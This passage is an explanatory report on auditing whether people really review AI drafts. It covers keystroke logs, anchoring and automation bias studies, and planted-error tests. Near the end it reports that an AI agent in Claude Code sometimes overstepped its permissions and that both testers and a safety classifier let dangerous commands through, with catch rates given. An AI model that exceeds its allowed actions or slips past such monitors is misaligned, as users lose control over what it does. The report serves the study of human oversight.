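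A measure of shared themes can also miss changes to a conclusion, because it treats a corrected claim much like one that the scientists accepted in full. The AI draft claimed "full scientific consensus" that the current system was weakening, and the scientists contradicted it. They also downgraded the confidence in human responsibility from "Medium" to "Low". Buck and colleagues regard these as the two most consequential corrections.

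The amount of changed text also doesn't show how much work a person did. The scientists could edit by hand or tell the AI what to revise, and the AI carried out about 80% of the revisions. A long list of changes can come from an expert's short instruction that draws on years of knowledge or from a vague request for improvement that draws on none.

### Review that did remove errors

An auditor can learn much more from an edit trace when they also know what the text should have contained. Zhou and colleagues had the original recordings of 217 dictated notes, so they could identify the wrong words at each stage. Speech recognition software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor who had dictated it reviewed and signed it. The software's draft contained at least one clinically significant error in 138 notes (63.6%). That number fell to 32 (14.7%) after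 the transcriptionists' corrections and to 17 (7.8%) after the doctors signed.

This is good evidence that people can find and remove errors in machine-made text. But the notes date from 2016, before generative AI, and many of the software's mistakes were easy to notice. In one note, a patient who had been driving a Camry was "driving an Academy". Modern AI drafts read much more smoothly, so they give reviewers fewer such warnings.

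*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in the share of notes with a significant error when discussing how clinicians edit and approve drafts. But most of the improvement came before the doctors' review. The number of notes with a significant error fell by 106 after transcriptionists edited them and by another 15 after the doctors reviewed them. The doctors' review reduced the number of significant errors from 41 to 21. If the doctors introduced no new errors, they caught about 49% of those that remained, even though they were checking words they had dictated themselves. An office that has replaced its transcriptionists with AI and kept only the doctor's signature shouldn't expect the full reduction.

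One surviving error was an omission. A doctor prescribed the painkiller oxycodone every four hours "PRN" ("as needed"), but the software left out "PRN". Neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back, so the signed note appears to prescribe regular doses. O'Kane and colleagues likewise warn that omissions may be especially hard to find.

An edit that restores an omission is unusually strong evidence of judgment. The Melbourne doctors made 872 additions to their AI-drafted notes. Akhlaghi and colleagues used a language model to compare these additions with transcripts of the consultations, and about 83% contained information that was in the transcript but missing from the AI's draft. A doctor can't recover a missing fact from the draft alone, so one who adds it must have remembered the patient or consulted another record.

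The equivalent in Nevada would be a referee who adds testimony that the AI left out of the draft ruling. An auditor could find these additions by comparing the draft, the signed ruling and the transcript. One addition would show that the referee used knowledge of the case on that point, but not that the referee checked the rest. If there are no additions, the drafts may have been complete or the referee may not have looked for gaps. The auditor would have to compare some unedited drafts with their transcripts to find out which.

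### Keystrokes and revision replay

A saved draft and a signed text show the result of editing but not the order of the changes or the attempts the reviewer abandoned. A keystroke log records each insertion, deletion and cursor movement with its time. Software can use the log to replay the session, so an auditor can see how the document changed as the reviewer worked.

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed 869 such logs from people revising computer science abstracts. Each paper had one abstract written by its human authors and another by an AI. The logs contained 236,033 edits, or about 270 per session. Before editing, the AI abstracts were better sentence by sentence, for instance in making clear who did what, while the human ones were more coherent as a whole. These differences remained after editing.

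Hundreds of keystrokes can therefore leave a text's basic character unchanged. People's edits also tended to improve weak passages and make strong ones slightly worse, so a longer keystroke log doesn't mean a better abstract. Because all these measures concern style, the study can't show whether the editors would have caught a false result.

The study also found that people edit differently when they know an AI wrote the text. Among editors with at least a master's degree, disclosure reduced the share of edits that restructured an AI abstract by 16.1 percentage points and increased the share that replaced words or phrases by 18.8 points. A reviewer who makes only small substitutions may therefore have considered the argument but been reluctant to restructure a text they knew to be AI-written, and an auditor who sees only those edits might wrongly conclude that the reviewer hadn't thought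 about it.

Keystroke timing may also help distinguish composing from copying. Writers tend to pause before difficult passages because they are still working out what to write, whereas someone copying a finished text is limited mostly by typing speed. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) measures this as the correlation between the complexity of each piece of text and the length of the pause before it. The correlation is typically between 0.35 and 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying.

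Condrey trained a statistical model to distinguish composing from either copying or imitation, using seven features of typing rhythm. He tested it on 4,971 writers, each time on one whose data the model had not seen. Its AUC was 0.83, so given one random session from each category, it would rank the two wrongly 17% of the time. That error rate is too high for an employer to discipline someone on the score alone.

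The result comes from a single-author paper by Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic. The writers in the study were mostly university-educated adults typing academic work on desktop keyboards. Condrey warns that the method may misjudge people who write in a second language, have a motor impairment, use a screen reader or type on a phone. Stress and tiredness can also change a person's typing rhythm. He suggests first recording how each person normally types, which would reduce some of these errors but require the office to collect more personal data.

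Typing rhythm can at best show who typed a text, not who did the thinking. For most AI drafts it can't show even that, because the reviewer has little to type. Keystroke records are more useful when an office requires reviewers to write something themselves, such as a peer review or a statement of reasons.

### A certificate for the writing process

*HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that combines most of these records. Whoever sets the task chooses the rules, including whether writers may use AI for polishing, for questions, for everything or not at all. The platform records what writers type, delete and paste, what help they request from the built-in AI, and when they leave the workspace and return. It then issues a certificate with a replay of the session, the rules, and a breakdown of how much text the writer typed, pasted or took from the AI. A digital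 signature lets readers check that nobody has altered the protected parts of the certificate.

Humanly's log can show whether a reviewer wrote a draft before asking the AI to polish it. This would help conference organizers, whose detectors can mistake AI-polished reviews for AI-written ones. The reviewer also gets evidence to use in their own defence.

Humanly includes a detector for sessions in which an AI agent, rather than a person, operates the keyboard. In a test, it detected 17 of 20 agent sessions and wrongly flagged none of 17 human sessions. With so few human sessions, the true rate of wrongful flags could plausibly be as high as 16%.

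Zhu and colleagues state that a certificate can't prove anyone's intention and is not a verdict on authorship. It covers only what happens inside the platform, so it can't rule out help from elsewhere. If Nevada used the system for rulings, a replay could show that a referee opened the AI draft, selected a paragraph about the resignation, left for eight minutes and returned to delete a sentence. The referee might have been checking the case file during those eight minutes, but the log wouldn't show it.

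### Privacy and the effect of being watched

Keystroke replays are the most detailed records and also the most intrusive, because they preserve sentences that a person typed and then deleted. If a referee writes that a warehouse worker is lying, then deletes it, the worker's lawyer may later ask for the log. The deleted sentence could reveal bias, but it could also show that the referee reconsidered a first reaction, which independent judgment should allow. Referees who expect strangers to read what they delete may stop writing down their first reactions.

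Typing rhythm also raises a privacy problem because it can identify a person. Condrey proposes rounding the recorded times to multiples of five milliseconds, which would blur the fine timing that identifies a typist but preserve the much longer pauses for thought. The proposal is sensible, but he projects its privacy protection from other studies and has not tested it on rounded data.

People whose writing is recorded view the system less favorably than people who check the results. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 writers and 30 people who checked the certificates. The checkers rated the certificates' fairness and trustworthiness at 4.36 out of 5. Writers gave an average of 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety, and some were uneasy about such detailed recording. The writers were paid participants doing a single task, so employees who are recorded every day,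 with their jobs at stake, may object more strongly. The researchers recommend telling writers what the system records, who can see it and how long the office will keep it, and giving them a way to appeal.

An office can avoid much of this intrusion by collecting only the records it needs to answer each question. To test whether a referee had time to read a ruling, it needs only the ruling's length and the times the referee opened and signed it. To find testimony the referee restored to the draft, it needs the draft, the signed ruling and the transcript. Neither test requires keystroke records, and an agency that handles benefit appeals should already have a transcript and a signed ruling for every case.

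Being watched can also change the behaviour that the auditor wants to measure. Some reviewers will read more carefully if they know the office logs their time, a benefit that lasts as long as the logging does. But if managers praise referees for longer reviews, some will just leave rulings open, and if managers count edits, some will change a word in every ruling. So an office shouldn't set targets for review time or the number of edits. Records from before reviewers knew that anyone would examine them are usually better evidence of how they normally work, provided the office had a lawful reason to keep them.

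## Measuring how far a draft moves its reviewer

Edit traces and time logs record what a referee did after opening an AI draft, but they can't show what the referee would have decided without it. Finding that out requires comparing decisions people make with and without seeing a first answer. Psychologists have run such comparisons since the 1970s, starting with numerical estimates.

### Anchoring, from a wheel of fortune to the courtroom

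Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw the number 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. A 55-point difference in starting numbers therefore produced a 20-point difference in median estimates, about 36% as large. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

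People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The correct answer is 40,320. A referee who forms an impression from the first pages of a file may likewise stay too close to it, so removing the AI draft would not remove all anchoring.

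Anchoring also affects judges. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience sentenced a man in a fictional rape case. A computer science student in the role of prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, again a little over a third of the 22-month gap between the demands.

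A judge might reasonably take a sentencing demand as a hint about the usual punishment, even if it comes from a student. To rule this out, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used random demands in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Englich (2006) describes the experiments in *Blind or Biased*. Practising judges and prosecutors read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a demand for three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. In another experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. The higher number led to longer sentences in both experiments. Yet 79% of the junior lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision, so a reviewer's assurance that a draft had no influence is weak evidence.

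One explanation for anchoring is that people test the first answer by asking whether it could be true, which brings supporting evidence to mind. A referee who asks "Did he resign?" after reading a draft that says so will more easily remember testimony that supports it. Mussweiler and colleagues report that an anchor's effect can last a week and that warning people about it did not help.

Later findings are more mixed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect, but a smaller one, or none, when the number was random, when people had incentives to be accurate or when researchers tried to counteract the bias. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants in total. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in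 studies without one. The second figure is probably larger because studies without a control group compare a high number with a low one, and the two shift judgments in opposite directions. The first is closer to what an auditor wants to measure, the difference between having a draft and having none. Both figures may be too high, because Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results were less likely to be published.

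The dice are therefore a poor model of an AI draft. A draft usually contains information about the case, and a referee has good reason to think so. The anchoring experiments show that a first answer can move experienced professionals, but when that answer is useful, we also need to know how far it should move them.

### Weight of advice

Researchers who study advice measure its influence with a simple ratio:

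weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a caseworker assesses a claimant's disability at 40%, opens an AI draft that recommends 60%, and then signs an assessment of 55%. The caseworker moved 15 of the 20 points towards the draft, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if the caseworker had stayed at 40%, and 1 if they had adopted the draft's 60%.

A high weight can be appropriate. If the caseworker's errors and the AI's errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate mixture gives the AI's advice a weight of *h*² / (*h*² + *a*²), where *h* and *a* are the typical sizes of the caseworker's and the AI's errors. If both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the caseworker is typically wrong by 20 points and the AI by 10, it is 0.8, and our caseworker should have moved slightly further. The best weight rises as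 AI improves, so an auditor who treats a high weight as over-reliance will end up faulting people who rely on accurate advice to a sensible degree.

Professionals sometimes change their answers too little in response to AI output. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

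The measure also has practical limits. It requires the reviewer to give a first judgment before seeing the draft, and asking for one can change the review, which is why some offices use it as a safeguard. The measure is undefined when the first judgment already agrees with the draft. In a yes-or-no decision such as an unemployment appeal, each disagreement can only score 0 or 1, so the average is just the share of disagreements in which the reviewer gave way. The most important limit is that the same shift toward the draft gives the same ratio whether the draft was right or wrong.

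### Withholding the draft at random

Another design withholds drafts at random instead of asking anyone for a first judgment. In Nevada, the AI tool could draft a ruling in every appeal, but the agency would send a random half of the cases to referees without the drafts and store those drafts. Experienced referees would later determine the right outcome in each case. They would not see the original decisions or the drafts, which could influence them too. The auditor could then sort all the cases, including those where the original referee never saw a draft, by whether the draft was right.

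The table shows what the agency might find. The figures are invented.

| | Correct rulings without the draft | Correct rulings with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the draft was right | 80% | 95% |
| Cases where the draft was wrong | 60% | 40% |

If 10% of the drafts were wrong, showing them would raise the share of correct rulings from 78% to 89.5%. With these figures, the drafts would increase accuracy as long as fewer than 43% of them were wrong. But every 100 wrong drafts would lead referees to the wrong outcome in 20 cases they would otherwise have decided correctly.

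Only the second row, where the draft is wrong, helps an auditor judge independence. When the draft is right, a referee who reads it and rightly drops a mistaken view reaches the same correct outcome as one who signs without reading. When the draft is wrong, a referee who signs without reading is right 0% of the time, while the referees in the table are right 40% of the time, which is their catch rate.

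The same row shows that referees working without the drafts were right 60% of the time. They would still have decided 40 of every 100 such cases wrongly, so it would be unfair to blame the drafts for all 60 errors. The unaided figure also helps to separate over-reliance from bad luck, because if 60% of referees working alone reach the right answer, the files usually contain enough to find it.

The main obstacle is the number of cases required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%, the auditor needs about 97 wrong drafts in each group, or 194 altogether. If 2% of drafts are wrong, that takes about 9,700 appeals, and referees would have to write half of those rulings without AI. Most offices don't have that many appeals. Researchers who study professionals usually solve the problem by supplying wrong advice on purpose.

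### Doctors with right and wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 trainee radiologists on 15 fictional breast cases. Each case was a written report with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was reasonable in one version and badly wrong in the other. Each trainee saw one version of each case, chosen at random, so the wrong estimates did not fall on harder cases. The table shows the share of mammograms that Dratsch's radiologists rated correctly and the share of cases in which the trainees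 chose the right next step, such as a biopsy.

| Reviewers | Correct with right AI advice | Correct with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch's radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch's radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch's radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Trainees in years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Trainees in years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

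These falls overstate the harm from wrong advice. Neither experiment had doctors judge the cases without AI, so the gap between the columns also includes the benefit of right advice. Wrong advice also doesn't explain all of the junior trainees' errors, since they put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right category even with a reasonable estimate.

The junior trainees rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones, so they seem to have sensed a problem. Yet when the AI gave a wrong estimate for a malignant case, the share who chose the right next step fell from 92% to 48%. Among all the trainees who categorised a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, 19.4% still chose the next step that fitted the AI's error. A referee could similarly write an accurate account of the worker's testimony and then sign a conclusion that doesn't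 follow from it.

It isn't clear how well experience protects people from wrong advice. The senior trainees hardly faltered, while Dratsch's most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the advice was wrong. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with mammograms, found no significant difference by experience. Its participants had a 78% chance of diagnosing correctly when the suggestion was correct and a 72% chance of diagnosing incorrectly when it was incorrect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. The very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings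 with and without AI. Because the study includes unaided readings, we can attribute the inexperienced readers' change to the marks. But the experienced group was tiny, and an office would be unwise to assume its senior staff are immune.

Training reviewers to evaluate AI output critically does not guarantee that they will catch its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included this skill. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference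 of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

Wrong recommendations probably lowered scores by more than 14 points on the cases where they appeared. If the scores cover all six cases and the physicians did equally well on the three with sound recommendations, the whole difference came from the other three, where it would be about 28 points. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained people can still be misled, but not whether training reduced the harm.

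Advice can also mislead people by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Of these results, this one is the closest to the case of a Nevada draft that omits a document. A referee who might have noticed the document in the file could be less likely to look for it after reading a draft that seems complete.

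Human advice can mislead reviewers too. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A judge who signs a clerk's draft faces some of the same risk, so offices should compare AI drafting with the way they worked before, rather than with a reviewer whom nobody influences.

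### When the AI gives its reasons

The medical experiments mostly tested the effect of a rating, a mark or a risk estimate. A draft ruling also gives reasons for its result, which could make errors easier to spot or just make the result more convincing.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 people who screened 48 innovations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, the innovations were real entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, and the screeners were 72 experts and 156 members of its community. One group worked without AI, another saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail each entry, and a third also saw GPT-4's written reasons.

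Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when the AI recommended rejecting an entry. Both AI groups made better decisions than the group without AI. Adding written reasons increased agreement further but did not improve the decisions. Lane and colleagues found that people agreed more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, which suggests they treated a coherent argument as a sign of a correct one.

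Signing a draft that gives reasons may therefore be weaker evidence of judgment than signing a bare recommendation. Whether reasons make decisions worse is less certain. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that screeners went against an expert panel and passed up promising innovations. But the experts were judging untested ideas and could have been wrong themselves, whereas a biopsy can usually show whether a patient has cancer.

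Other experiments also found that AI explanations can sway people toward wrong answers. In a trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading AI explanations reduced accuracy, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over having none. Biswas and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating the False Trust*) found that an AI's reasoning made people more likely to accept its answer whether or not the answer was right. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw arguments both for and against, whereas a draft ruling normally gives only one side.

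Explanations don't always increase agreement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work by Martens and colleagues in which written narratives helped people understand how an AI had reached its prediction but didn't affect whether they agreed with it. Timing seems to matter too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Columbia University researchers found even physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds, particularly if it came with an explanation. Nevada's referees have an advantage because they hold the hearing before the draft exists.

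### From the experiment to the office

Most of these studies used cases in which a mistake harmed nobody. Real responsibility might make people more careful, and the smaller anchoring effects in studies with incentives somewhat support this. But offices also have queues and tired staff, which could have the opposite effect. The physicians in Qazi's study had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, within the 10 to 30 minutes that Nevada expects a review to take, while Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds.

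The error rates are much less realistic. Wrong advice made up 30% of Dratsch's main test and half of the cases in the studies by Qazi and Dusunceli Atman. Sánchez therefore concludes that such experiments show doctors are susceptible, but not how much harm occurs in practice. If each wrong draft reduces the chance of a correct ruling by 20 percentage points, as in the invented Nevada figures, an error rate of 30% causes six extra wrong rulings in every 100. An error rate of 2% causes 0.4.

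However, each wrong draft may do more harm in an office, where reviewers who rarely see errors tend to check less. The laboratory figures could therefore overstate both the total number of bad decisions and how many wrong drafts an office's reviewers would catch.

Better models will probably widen this difference. Some of the experiments used GPT-4 or a close relative, and current language models make far fewer mistakes. The results are still relevant because people have not changed, and in several of the studies the researchers chose which advice was wrong, so the quality of the model hardly mattered. But wrong answers are now rarer and often harder to recognise. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. An office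 that switches to a better model should expect more correct decisions and, unless it takes preventive steps, a lower catch rate.

The strongest evidence from real practice concerns benefits. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. An interim analysis found the same rate of false alarms in both groups, so the readers were right, at least on average, to let the AI influence them. But Sánchez points out that a radiologist can quickly check a marked spot by looking at it again, whereas checking a diagnosis in a difficult case takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez offers this as an untested explanation for why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A referee checking a Nevada ruling can likewise look up the cited statute in a minute, but has to think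 through the testimony again to decide whether the worker really resigned.

### What an average says about one signed decision

Even a large average effect leaves individual decisions hard to interpret. InThinking, a teaching website, reports results from one of the rape-case experiments. Judges who considered a demand of two months gave an average sentence of 18.78 months (standard deviation 9.11), while those who considered a demand of 34 months gave an average of 28.70 months (standard deviation 6.53). If the sentences in each group followed a bell curve, a random judge from the high-demand group would still have given a shorter sentence than a random judge from the low-demand group about 19% of the time. Under the same assumption, someone who knew only that a judge had chosen 25 months, and who initially thought either demand equally likely, could be just 60% sure that the judge had seen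 the higher one.

Suppose the warehouse worker learns that he was wrongly refused and wants to show that the AI draft caused the mistake. In the invented Nevada figures, referees who see 100 wrong drafts decide 60 of the cases wrongly and would have decided 40 wrongly without the drafts, so the drafts account for at least 20 of the 60 errors, or a third. The share is higher if some wrong drafts were so poor that they alerted referees who would otherwise have erred. A third would not meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". The eye-tracking study gives a higher share if we treat its medians as ordinary rates. Readers missed 61% of the relevant cancers with AI and 29% without it, so the AI accounts for at least 52% of the misses.

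These probabilities are for a typical case and a typical reviewer. They would change if the worker could show that his referee signed 60 rulings that day or that the draft left out a document the referee had never opened.

*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that most tests of susceptibility give very unreliable scores for individuals, so they are a poor way for an office to screen its referees. Anchoring can have a strong effect on average and still be useless for ranking people, because most people move by similar amounts and chance accounts for much of the remaining difference. The same referee might do badly on a set of trivia questions in the morning and well in the afternoon. The share of wrong drafts that a referee catches on the job would be far more relevant, but the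 office needs enough wrong drafts to calculate it.

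## Planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them

An office with too few wrong drafts to measure its catch rate can plant errors, deliberately putting mistakes into drafts to see whether reviewers catch them. The auditor already knows about these mistakes, so they don't have to wait for someone else to find them, as happened with the errors in Judge Wingate's order.

In Nevada, a test could run like this:

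1. Choose errors that would harm someone and that a referee could find. The tool's own history supplies two kinds, a citation to the wrong state law and a missing document.
2. Insert them at a low rate, such as one draft in 50, at random and without warning.
3. Stop them from doing harm. The referee's signature on an altered draft should issue nothing, and the system should reveal the test as soon as the referee has signed or rejected the draft.
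4. Count the errors that the referee caught, using a rule written beforehand. Fixing a comma in the sentence with the wrong statute doesn't count. The auditor also needs to count correct drafts that the referee rejected, because someone who rejects everything catches every error.
5. Report the catch rate for each kind of error, with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

Most of these rules reflect experience at airports, which have tested their security staff in this way since 1999.

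### False bombs on real X-rays

Threat image projection software adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener calls for a search, the software reveals whether the threat is real and records the result. The US Federal Aviation Administration began deploying it in late 1999 to keep screeners alert, train them and measure their performance, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a 2003 report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

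The FAA also sent agents through checkpoints with real test objects. Its standard tests used guns or simulated bombs in uncluttered bags, which a government inspector said screeners would find difficult to miss. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over screening after the attacks of September 2001, made its covert tests hard in order to expose weaknesses. Results depended on the difficulty of the test as well as the skill of the screener, so neither agency's tests reliably estimated how many real weapons screeners would catch.

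Many countries now require threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who miss too many false threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the false threats.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

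The false images also make threats less rare, which matters because people often miss things they seldom see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to a hospital's breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a separate session, they missed only 12% of the cancers. An auditor who gives referees a special batch of drafts, half of them wrong, will therefore probably overestimate how many errors they catch in normal work.

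Extremely rare targets are even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of the mobile game Airport Scanner found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) argues instead that searchers' attention drifts when targets are rare.

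Researchers separate ability from readiness to reject by looking at both kinds of mistake. Their measure of ability is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of wrong drafts that a referee rejects, *F* is the share of correct drafts that the referee rejects, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A referee who rejects 90% of wrong drafts and 20% of correct ones has a *d′* of about 2.1, and so does one who rejects 70% and 5.5%. With 20 wrong drafts in 1,000, the first referee stops four more wrong rulings than the second but also rejects about 142 more correct drafts. A catch rate alone would make the first referee look more skilled, when the two differ only in how readily they reject.

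Planting targets can also change how well people search. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of X-rays, with many threats in the fourth set and few in the others. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

However, planting errors may only help reviewers catch the kind of error planted. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare T or O among similar shapes. When the researchers planted extra examples of only one letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. An office that plants only wrong statutes may likewise train its referees to check statutes, so its measured catch rate rises while they overlook as many missing documents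 as before. Planting errors also does not replace a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each case.

In all these experiments, people looked for objects in images. Following a legal argument is a different task, so the percentages don't transfer to rulings, but the reasons for keeping planted errors rare and varied probably still apply.

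### Anthropic's test with one dangerous command

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, describes a planted-error test of people approving an AI's proposed actions. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

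The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The 95% interval is about 12% to 16%, so chance can't explain the low rate. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", an AI classifier that approves or blocks each action without asking the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The table shows how the results overlapped.

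| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester caught it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding their review to auto mode would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053. The two checks seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands. An office that relies on people to catch what its software misses should test for this overlap.

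Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as the company acknowledges, but a careful reader should have rejected the planted prompt.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan resembles a draft ruling more than a permission prompt does, because it sets out a whole course of action. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. Still, the contrast with permission prompts suggests that people think harder about one substantial proposal than about a small request that follows dozens of others.

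The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They lost nothing by approving a command that would delete somebody else's practice files, and some may have assumed that the organisers had made everything safe. Real users might be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which should have raised the catch rate. The study can't show which influence was stronger.

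Fatigue may explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have been more likely to reach 50 of them, so the later group may have been less careful from the start.

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the study also can't show how catch rates differed between people. Perhaps nearly everyone would catch such a command one time in seven, or perhaps one person in seven would always catch it. An agency would need to know which, because it would respond to the first by changing the job and to the second by training particular people. To find out, it would have to plant several errors for each referee.

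Anthropic had an interest in a low human score. It published the result in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans and replace most permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. It reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action.

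In the comment *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that repeatedly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe. He points out that auto mode would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

Anthropic built the classifier and commissioned the test, which is a reason to be careful with the comparison between people and auto mode. Its interest casts less doubt on the finding that people miss many dangerous commands. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half.

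### How many planted errors are enough

An auditor can tell a careful referee from an idle one with just five planted errors. A referee who catches 90% of errors will catch at least three of the five about 99% of the time, while one who catches 10% will do so less than 1% of the time.

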